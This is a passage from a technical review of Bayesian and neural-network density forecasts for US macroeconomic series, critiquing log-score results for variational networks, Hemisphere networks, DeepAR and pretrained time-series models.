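| 0.7 | −201 | −0.8 |
| 1.5 | −45 | −0.2 |
| 3 | −13 | −0.1 |

With all predictors, five of the six sampled networks with constant noise scored between −5.3 and −6.1. Almost all of this comes from one outcome out of 252. A constant standard deviation of about 0.25 points, estimated from ordinary months, is enough to produce the published averages.

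April 2020 also dominates the result for Bayes by Backprop, though less severely. A density with a standard deviation of 0.5 to 0.7 points in that month would produce its average of −0.87, depending on how badly the benchmark did. A chart in the earlier version shows that, by the end of 2019, no model's cumulative log score for employment was more than about 60 points behind that of the linear regression on all 120 predictors. The average scores imply that Bayes by Backprop was about 240 points behind a year later, so at least three quarters of its deficit arose in 2020. For industrial production, the same calculation gives at least 40%.

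The sixth sampled network, a deep one with a separate mixture of nonlinear functions in each layer, had puzzling results. Without stochastic volatility, it scored 0.28 for employment and 0.03 for industrial production. Its point forecasts were about as accurate as the others', so it did not predict the collapse. Its density for April 2020 must have been several times as wide as in ordinary months, and with constant noise only the weights could have widened it so much. Hauzenberger and colleagues interpret this as a sign that deep networks are more robust to a wrong volatility model. They may be right, but the same architecture scored −4.72 when it used only the last value of employment and −2.42 with eight components, and a deep network that shared one mixture across all layers scored −5.93 with all predictors. The result depends on one month and one version of the network, so it needs replication,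 ideally with several runs of the sampler.

Stochastic volatility helped in April because employment had already fallen by about 2% in March, several times the usual monthly change. That fall raised the estimated noise variance before the model made its April forecast. The March density could not have widened in the same way, because the variance estimate rises only after large errors. A quarterly model would have had no such intermediate signal, because the largest fall in GDP came after only a moderate one.

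The positive results for the sampled networks also seem to rest on a few months. The shallow network with flexible functions beat the benchmark in 54.0% of months for inflation and industrial production and 55.6% for employment. The deep one did so in only 48.8%, 46.4% and 53.6%. With 252 months, the standard error of such a share is about 3 points, so the networks' win rates are close to what chance would produce, and their average gains come from the size of the wins.

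For employment, the significance level gives a rough idea of how concentrated the gains are. The average gain of 0.36 is significant at the 10% level but not at the 5% level, so its standard error is between 0.22 and 0.28. If the monthly differences are uncorrelated, their standard deviation is then between 3.5 and 4.5 points. One month with a gain of 55 to 70 points, out of a total of 91, would produce a standard deviation of that size.

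Hauzenberger and colleagues reran the comparison with data ending in December 2019. They report that the networks still beat all competing models and that the differences for employment were only "slightly less pronounced". The significance levels suggest a larger drop in the employment gains, unless the monthly differences are strongly correlated. The reported results are easier to believe for inflation and industrial production, where the gains are smaller but significant at the 5% level.

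### The best score that a constant width allows

The comparison with the sampled networks has a weakness, since their constant-noise scores depend so heavily on one month. A calculation that does not involve them gives a cleaner estimate of what constant noise costs. For a normal density with the same standard deviation s in every month, the average log score is

−½ log(2πs²) − MSE/(2s²)

where MSE is the mean squared forecast error. The best value of s² is the MSE itself, and the score is then −1.42 − log(RMSE), where RMSE is the root mean squared error. No forecaster could reach this score except by luck, because it requires knowing the size of future errors. It is a ceiling for any normal density of constant width with those point forecasts.

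In the earlier version, the benchmark's RMSE is 1.16 for inflation, 1.75 for industrial production and 3.50 for employment, and its average log scores are −1.45, −1.33 and −1.88. For employment, the RMSE of Bayes by Backprop was 1.01 times the benchmark's, or 3.54, so the ceiling on its average log score is −1.42 − ln 3.54 = −2.68. That is 0.80 below the benchmark's score. The table repeats this calculation for the other settings, with both columns relative to the benchmark.

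| Series | Predictors | Ceiling for constant width | Bayes by Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | Own last value | −0.15 | −0.19 |
| Inflation | Eight components | −0.16 | −0.11 |
| Inflation | All 120 | −0.15 | −0.12 |
| Industrial production | Own last value | −0.57 | −0.81 |
| Industrial production | Eight components | −0.59 | −0.46 |
| Industrial production | All 120 | −0.58 | −0.41 |
| Employment | Own last value | −0.80 | −0.96 |
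| Employment | Eight components | −0.80 | −0.59 |
| Employment | All 120 | −0.80 | −0.87 |

Even the best constant width, chosen with perfect hindsight, would have left these point forecasts well below the benchmark. With all 120 predictors, Bayes by Backprop falls short of that ceiling only for employment, by 0.07, and exceeds it for inflation and industrial production. Constant noise therefore explains almost all of its deficit against the benchmark, which agrees with the comparison against the sampled networks. The gaps for inflation are only slightly larger than the rounding error in the published figures, but those for industrial production are clearly larger.

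A network that beats the ceiling must have had wider densities when its errors were large. Bayes by Backprop is below the ceiling all three times when its only input is the last value of the series, but above it five times out of six with more predictors. This suggests that the extra width came from the spread of the network's forecasts due to its weights, which grows when inputs are extreme, as many indicators were in the spring of 2020. That growth helped but was far too small, as the April 2020 arithmetic shows.

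### Do variational methods ignore weight uncertainty?

Hauzenberger and colleagues justify MCMC partly by arguing that variational inference "neglects any parameter uncertainty in the predictive distributions" and so understates the predictive variance. This is wrong for Bayes by Backprop, which draws new weights for each simulated forecast. Their own slides describe the algorithm as learning a distribution over the weights. The statement would be true if a forecaster fitted that distribution and then used only its means.

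The scores do not support the claim either. With 120 predictors and 480 months, weight uncertainty in a linear model adds about 25% to the noise variance, as in the earlier regression with 75 predictors and 300 quarters. Ignoring it completely would lower the average log score by ½(0.25 − log 1.25), or 0.013, but Bayes by Backprop scored 0.12 below the benchmark for inflation and 0.87 below it for employment. With a single predictor, the loss from ignoring weight uncertainty would be too small to measure, yet the deficits are 0.19, 0.81 and 0.96.

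A narrower version of the claim has better support. The independent weights in Bayes by Backprop can badly understate uncertainty at unusual combinations of inputs, as the two-weight example showed, and April 2020 was such a case. The puzzling deep network fits this explanation, because its weights apparently produced a much wider density that month. The other five sampled networks do not, because they also used draws from the posterior itself but, with constant noise, assigned the April outcome far less probability than Bayes by Backprop did.

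In the earlier version, Hauzenberger and colleagues blame the poor scores on "too narrow predictive bounds", because the network fell furthest behind in extreme periods. A density with constant noise also does worst in those periods, even if its width is right on average. The average log score cannot show whether the bounds are too narrow, because a deficit of 0.12 can come from a normal density that is about 50% too wide or one that is about 27% too narrow. Coverage rates or a PIT histogram would distinguish the two. The 252 months are enough to make these checks informative, since a correct 95% band would miss about 13 outcomes, with a standard error of 3.5. The paper reports neither check for any of its models, so the sampled networks' calibration also remains untested.

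### Variational networks for sovereign risk

Only a few other researchers have applied variational networks to macroeconomic forecasting. Petropoulos, Siakoulis and colleagues (2023), in *Macroeconomic forecasting and sovereign risk assessment using deep learning techniques*, trained them on the ELBO to forecast nine US series together, including GDP growth, inflation, unemployment and government debt, in order to assess the risk that a government fails to repay its debt. They trained on 1973 to 2005 and tested on 2006 to 2018. They present uncertainty estimates as an advantage of the Bayesian approach, but they report only mean squared and mean absolute errors and do not evaluate any density.

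The variational network with rectified linear units gave accurate point forecasts when Petropoulos and colleagues re-estimated it every month. Its mean squared error for GDP growth was 0.48, compared with 2.59 for both an average of linear regressions and a network with ordinary dropout. The linear average had a lower error for exports, at 72.6 against 87.9, which contradicts their claim that the variational network won everywhere. They also chose the networks' settings on randomly selected months. Most of the targets are changes over a year, so neighbouring months share eleven twelfths of their data, and a randomly chosen validation month is an easy test for a network trained on the months either side of it.

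## Quarterly US densities from networks that output their own variance

Most of Bayes by Backprop's deficit in the monthly comparison came from assuming constant noise. The sampled networks avoided this problem by estimating stochastic volatility along with their weights. A network can also forecast the noise variance from the same indicators it uses to forecast the mean, which requires a different loss function but no sampler or distribution over the weights. Goulet Coulombe, Frenette and Klieber (2023), in *From Reactive to Proactive Volatility Modeling with Hemisphere Neural Networks*, adapted this old idea to quarterly US data, where the simple version fails.

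### One loss for the mean and the variance

The network has two outputs, a mean m(x) and a variance s²(x). If outcomes are normal given the inputs, the negative log-likelihood is, apart from constants,

Σ [(y_t − m(x_t))²/s²(x_t) + log s²(x_t)]

The first term penalises errors that are large relative to the forecast variance, and the second penalises wide densities. For a single quarter with error e, the sum is lowest at s² = e². A network that cannot fit each quarter separately outputs a variance near the average squared error of quarters with similar inputs, which is what a forecaster wants. Dividing by s² also gives volatile quarters less influence on the mean, as stochastic volatility does in the sampled networks.

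A large network can fit each quarter separately. The Hemisphere network has about a million parameters but fewer than 190 quarters of data to train on for its first forecast, for early 2007. Networks of that size often reproduce their training outcomes almost exactly and still give good point forecasts, a pattern that researchers call double descent. The variance estimate fails, however, because s² follows the training errors towards zero and log s² then falls without limit.

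Suppose the true noise standard deviation is 0.6. A network whose training errors and output standard deviation are all 0.6 has a loss of about −0.02 per quarter. If it memorises part of the noise and both fall to 0.06, the loss drops to −4.63, so training favours memorisation. But errors on new data are still about 0.6, so a density with a standard deviation of 0.06 has an average log score of −48 there, compared with −0.9 for a density with a standard deviation of 0.6.

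The variance output can overfit too. The network can keep the mean flat and set each quarter's s² to the squared distance between that quarter's growth and the mean, so quarters of average growth get a variance near zero. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues warn that overfitting the mean and overfitting the variance lead to vastly different models, and the forecaster cannot use the likelihood to choose between them. Fitting a variance model to the training errors afterwards does not help, because an overfitted mean leaves those errors close to zero.

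### Three remedies in the Hemisphere network

The name comes from an earlier inflation network in *A Neural Phillips Curve and a Deep Output Gap* (Goulet Coulombe, 2022), which split the predictors into separate branches, or hemispheres, for inflation expectations, economic slack and commodity prices, and added a branch for volatility by changing the loss. In the general version, one hemisphere produces the mean and the other the variance. They share two hidden layers, then each has two of its own, all with 400 units. The inputs are two lags of 248 series and 100 time trends, which let relationships change over time.

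The shared layers copy a feature of older volatility models, in which the variance depends on past forecast errors and therefore on the coefficients of the mean. They also allow the two behaviours in the paper's title. The variance is "reactive" when it rises after large errors, and "proactive" when indicators raise it before any large error has occurred. Stochastic volatility models allow only the reactive behaviour.

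The first remedy fixes the average of s²(x_t) over the training sample at a number ν, so the network can learn only how the variance differs from that average across quarters. To choose ν, Goulet Coulombe and colleagues train an ordinary network and average its squared errors on quarters left out of training. Fixing the average stops the variance from collapsing in all quarters at once, but the network can still lower its loss by shrinking the variance in some quarters and raising it in others. If it fits two quarters perfectly and ν is 0.36, variances of 0.0036 and 0.7164 give an average loss of −2.98, against −1.02 with 0.36 in both. Dropout during training, early stopping and averaging over many networks have to limit this shrinking.

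The second remedy is to train 1,000 networks, each on a random 80% of the sample. The sampling keeps or drops blocks of eight consecutive quarters, because neighbouring quarters share information, with growth in one quarter used as an input for the next. Each quarter is left out of training for about 200 networks. The average of their forecasts for that quarter has an error that memorisation has not shrunk. These errors are still somewhat too small, because the networks that forecast 1985 have trained on data from the 1990s, whereas a real forecaster has only past data.

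The third remedy uses the left-out errors ε_t to correct the variance. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues run the regression

log ε_t² = a + b log s²(x_t) + u_t

and replace each s²(x_t) with exp(a + b log s²(x_t)) times the average of exp(u_t). The intercept a corrects the overall level. The slope b corrects how strongly the variance moves. If b is 0.5, a quarter whose fitted variance is four times the typical one ends up with twice the typical variance, and if b is zero, the density has constant width. The last factor is necessary because the log of a squared error is usually well below the log of its average. With normal errors, omitting it would make the variance 72% too small.

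Uber's held-out noise estimate was a single constant from four months of data, whereas this regression has only two coefficients and draws on decades of left-out quarters, including several recessions. It guarantees roughly the right coverage within the sample, but the variance may behave differently afterwards.

### The ensemble as a treatment of weight uncertainty

Training a thousand separate networks also shows how much forecasts depend on the network weights. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues relate this approach to the weighted Bayesian bootstrap, which Michael Newton and Adrian Raftery introduced in 1994. That method repeatedly refits the model with random weights on the observations. Under suitable conditions, the refitted models approximate draws from the posterior. Training each network on a random 80% of the sample amounts to giving each block of observations a weight of zero or one.

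The spread among the refitted networks' forecasts, unlike the spread from dropout's masks, is wider where the data leave the forecast uncertain and shrinks as the sample grows. Each refit also estimates all the weights jointly, so the ensemble preserves the correlations between weights that Bayes by Backprop ignores. The method takes a thousand training runs. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues call that number "supreme overkill" for forecasting alone, but they need that many for the left-out errors.

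The spread can be the wrong size. In the simplest case, estimating average growth from 200 independent quarters with a noise variance of 0.42, the standard error is 0.046. The averages of random 80% subsamples have a standard deviation of only 0.023, because any two subsamples share most of their data. Random starting weights add some spread to an ensemble of networks, but the amount is unrelated to the posterior.

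The recalibration makes up for this on average. Like Uber's held-out errors, the corrected variance already includes weight uncertainty, so adding the ensemble's spread would count it twice. But in quarters unlike any in the sample, the networks may disagree widely, and a density whose width comes only from the corrected variance would not reflect that disagreement unless the variance hemisphere happened to extrapolate well.

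### Scores from 2007 to 2022

Goulet Coulombe and colleagues used FRED-QD, the quarterly counterpart of FRED-MD, to forecast five series one and four quarters ahead. They re-estimated the networks every two years and the other models every quarter. *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* reports negative log scores; the table here reverses the sign, so higher is better. The two-step network is an ordinary network trained on squared error, with stochastic volatility fitted afterwards to its errors on left-out observations. The autoregression also has a time-varying variance. The scores for GDP and unemployment exclude 2020.

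| Series and horizon | Hemisphere | Two-step network | Autoregression | DeepAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, 1 quarter | 3.87 | 3.70 | 3.69 | 3.23 |
| GDP growth, 4 quarters | 3.61 | 3.33 | 3.05 | −1.27 |
| Unemployment change, 1 quarter | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.04 | −0.10 |
| Unemployment change, 4 quarters | −0.03 | −0.62 | −0.70 | −2.91 |
| Inflation, 1 quarter | 3.41 | 2.72 | 3.32 | 3.52 |
| Inflation, 4 quarters | 3.30 | 3.39 | 3.40 | 1.27 |
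| Stock returns, 1 quarter | 1.52 | 1.30 | 1.39 | 1.13 |
| Stock returns, 4 quarters | 1.27 | 0.96 | 1.19 | −3.80 |
| Housing starts, 1 quarter | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.15 | 0.05 |
| Housing starts, 4 quarters | 0.66 | 0.51 | 1.06 | −0.35 |

The GDP scores are far above the scores of about −1 in earlier sections because of the units. Their size implies that growth is measured in log changes, where 1% is 0.01. Measuring it in percentage points would lower every GDP score by 4.6 and leave the gaps between models unchanged.

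The Hemisphere network beats the autoregression in seven of the ten rows and beats the two-step network in nine. The comparison with the two-step network is more informative because both networks have a changing variance and use left-out errors. It suggests that estimating the mean and variance together helps, although a variant of the two-step network with a GARCH variance, which depends only on past errors and past variances, beats the Hemisphere network on inflation at both horizons. Neither the slides for the paper nor the later tabulation gives standard errors for these differences, and the GDP scores cover only 60 quarters.

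For GDP one quarter ahead, the Hemisphere network's lead over the autoregression comes almost entirely from its point forecasts. Its root mean squared error is 15% lower, which by the rule from the monthly comparison accounts for log(1/0.85) = 0.16 of the 0.18 gap. Four quarters ahead, better point forecasts account for only about 0.14 of the 0.56 gap, and the rest comes from the width and shape of the densities. But the autoregression is a weak benchmark at that horizon. A Bayesian linear regression on the full set of predictors, with stochastic volatility, scored 3.51 and a sum of regression trees scored 3.55, so the network's lead over the best alternatives is only 0.06 to 0.10.

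The slides also report how much of the variation in the size of forecast errors each model's predicted volatility explains. Németh and Hadházi did not report this test for their GDP nowcasts. For GDP one quarter ahead in 2007–2019, the Hemisphere network explained 30%, the two-step networks 18% and 21%, and DeepAR 4%. The autoregression's figure was negative, so a constant would have done better. These figures support the claim that indicators help to predict the variance. However, adding 2021 and 2022 lowers the Hemisphere network's share from 30% to 18% for GDP, and from 49% to −123% for unemployment four quarters ahead.

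Housing starts show a similar weakness. Four quarters ahead, the autoregression's average score is 0.40 higher than the network's, and the network's slightly worse point forecasts explain only about 0.05 of that gap. Up to 2019 the gap was 0.17. The averages for the two periods imply that about two thirds of the total gap arose in the twelve quarters from 2020 to 2022, when the network's average score was around −0.3 and the autoregression's around 1.1. A model that forecasts the variance from hundreds of indicators can go wrong when those indicators take values outside its training data, and an autoregression has fewer ways to fail.

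The slides also report coverage for inflation one quarter ahead. The Hemisphere network's 68% band contained 67.3% of outcomes in 2007–2019 (35 of 52 quarters), and a PIT test found no sign of miscalibration. Over 2007–2022, coverage fell to 62.5% (40 of 64), because the band contained only 5 of the 12 outcomes in 2020–2022. A correct band would contain so few about one time in twenty. A version with separate branches for expectations, slack and commodity prices improved the log score by 0.19 over the full period, but its band also contained only 5 of the last 12 outcomes.

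*Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* expresses each model's log score as a percentage improvement on the autoregression and reports an average gain of 17.1% for the Hemisphere network and a loss of 99.7% for DeepAR. The ranking is believable, but the percentages depend on the units of the data, because changing the units shifts every log score by a constant. For example, the gain of 0.18 for GDP is 5% of the autoregression's score if growth is in log changes and 20% if it is in percentage points.

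### Why DeepAR failed

DeepAR also outputs a mean and a variance and trains on the normal likelihood. For GDP four quarters ahead, its point forecasts were about as accurate as the autoregression's, with a root mean squared error of 0.99 against 0.98. Its log score was 4.3 lower, so the width of its densities was the problem.

DeepAR's poor averages also come from very few quarters. For GDP four quarters ahead, it averaged 2.83 in 2007–2019, which is poor but not absurd. Its average over all 60 quarters was −1.27, so it must have averaged about −28 in the eight quarters of 2021 and 2022, when the autoregression averaged about 3.1. If the density had a standard deviation of half a percentage point, an average of −28 would require outcomes typically eight standard deviations from the centre. The same calculation gives an average of about −20 for unemployment. For stock returns four quarters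 ahead, the low scores came earlier. DeepAR averaged −4.99 in 2007–2019, a period that includes the financial crisis, and had an ordinary score afterwards.

Excluding 2020 from the scores may not have fully removed its influence, because four-quarter-ahead forecasts for 2021 start from 2020 data, which include the most extreme quarters in the sample. DeepAR uses past values of the series as inputs, and its training included no examples of how wide a density should be after such extreme values.

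DeepAR's training also lacks the three remedies: a constraint that stops the variance from following shrunken training errors, a correction based on left-out errors, and an ensemble that averages over unlucky fits. The networks have two layers of 400 recurrent cells each, far more capacity than a few hundred quarters of data can constrain. Amazon designed DeepAR to learn from many related series at once, such as the sales of thousands of products, where memorising any single series is much harder. This explanation fits the scores but remains an inference, because nobody has added the remedies to DeepAR one at a time. It also has to be reconciled with DeepAR's score for inflation one quarter ahead, which was the best of all the models in the table.

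Stochastic volatility does not always prevent poor density forecasts either. The regression trees included it, and their point forecasts of unemployment one quarter ahead were 13% more accurate than the benchmark's in 2007–2019, but their log score was −1.87, compared with 0.18 for the autoregression.

### Outputs beyond a normal density

A normal density is symmetric, and GDP growth has a longer lower tail than upper tail. Among machine learning alternatives, Goulet Coulombe and colleagues list a network by Jozef Baruník and Luboš Hanus (2022) that estimates a whole distribution without assuming its shape. It is a recurrent network with many outputs, each giving the probability that the outcome falls below one threshold. Training treats each threshold as a yes-or-no forecast and minimises

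−Σ_t Σ_j [1(y_t ≤ c_j) log F_j(x_t) + 1(y_t > c_j) log(1 − F_j(x_t))]

where c_j is the j-th threshold and F_j(x_t) the forecast probability of an outcome at or below it. Joining the probabilities across thresholds gives a cumulative distribution, which can be skewed or have several peaks. Baruník and Hanus used it to draw fan charts for macroeconomic series, with a Bayesian vector autoregression as the benchmark.

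The collapse described above cannot occur in the same form here, because the network outputs probabilities rather than a variance. But a flexible network can still memorise which past quarters fell below each threshold and push the probabilities towards zero and one. The tails are the hardest part to estimate. With 200 quarters, only ten lie below the 5% threshold, and some of these belong to the same recession. A flexible lower tail helps little if a few episodes determine its shape.

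A mixture density network outputs the weights, means and variances of several normal curves and trains on the likelihood of their weighted sum. *Risk forecasting using Long Short-Term Memory Mixture Density Networks* (2025) tested this on financial returns, for which daily data are plentiful. The networks' risk forecasts moved with short-term volatility but reacted to it less than those of a simple GARCH model. A network trained on a likelihood loss can learn when to widen its density, but it may not learn to widen it enough.

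### Adding dropout to a learned variance

Likelihood training and Monte Carlo dropout can also be combined, with a learned variance representing the noise and the dropout passes representing uncertainty about the weights. Montes-Galdón (2026) does this for monthly US inflation in *Deep-π*. His model explains inflation by its own past values and a slow-moving trend, which one network computes from 122 indicators. A second, smaller network uses the indicators and recent surprises to set the scale of the errors.

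The scale cannot collapse because the model keeps it between fixed lower and upper limits and lets it change only a little each month. When the network is trained to fit current inflation, it computes each month's scale from only the previous month's indicators. Montes-Galdón explains that with current indicators, the network could widen the density in the months it fits badly, which would reduce those months' weight in estimating the trend.

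For each forecast he ran 200 dropout passes and averaged the densities, which are Student-t and so have fatter tails than normal densities. The method is Gal and Ghahramani's, but with a learned, changing noise term in place of the fixed 1/τ. He re-estimated the model each month from December 2020 to November 2023 and scored the densities by log score and CRPS. The version trained to predict inflation over the following twelve months gave the most accurate densities at that horizon, ahead of an autoregression, a random walk and a standard trend model with stochastic volatility. Its point forecasts were about as good as the autoregression's.

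The test covers a single inflation surge and uses data that include later revisions. Its forecasts for the next year overlap so heavily that 36 months amount to about three independent outcomes. In early 2021, the model forecast inflation of nearly 4% over the next year, while professional forecasters expected 2.2%. Inflation turned out to be 7.3%. The model's closer forecast was useful, but a well-calibrated density also needed to put reasonable probability on an outcome more than three points above its centre.

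### Pretrained forecasting models

Pretrained networks such as TimesFM need no fitting to a new series, so they would solve the problem of short samples if the patterns they learned elsewhere carry over to macroeconomic data. *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting using Time Series Foundation Models* (Jetwiriyanon, Susnjak and Ranathunga, 2025) found that Salesforce's Moirai made much smaller errors than simple benchmarks on quarterly New Zealand data. For GDP growth in 2020–2022, its largest version had a mean absolute error of 2.54 points one quarter ahead, against 6.42 for repeating the last value. Lockdowns cannot be predicted from past growth alone, so Moirai's training data may have included similar figures. The abstract also describes the models' uncertainty estimates as well behaved, but all four of the study's accuracy measures score point forecasts.

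Data published after training rule out that kind of memorisation. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) forecast 101 monthly FRED-MD series from January 2025 to June 2026. From November 2025 on, automatically chosen ARIMA models, a classical linear method, had the lowest average scaled error, at 0.722. Google's TimesFM-3 had an error of 0.857 and beat only the naive benchmarks, partly because it extended recent movements too far, such as the 2024 cuts in short-term interest rates. *MACROCAST* (2026) addresses memorisation by pretraining a model on the data vintages available at each date, and compares it with a one-lag autoregression by root mean squared error. TabPFN, trained only on artificial tables, forecast GDP one quarter ahead with errors 10% below the autoregression's in 2007–2019, matching the median professional forecaster, and 2% above them from 2022 to early 2025. These comparisons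 measure only point accuracy. The quantiles, which are the reason to consider such models for density forecasts, still need to be evaluated by coverage rates and log scores on macroeconomic series.
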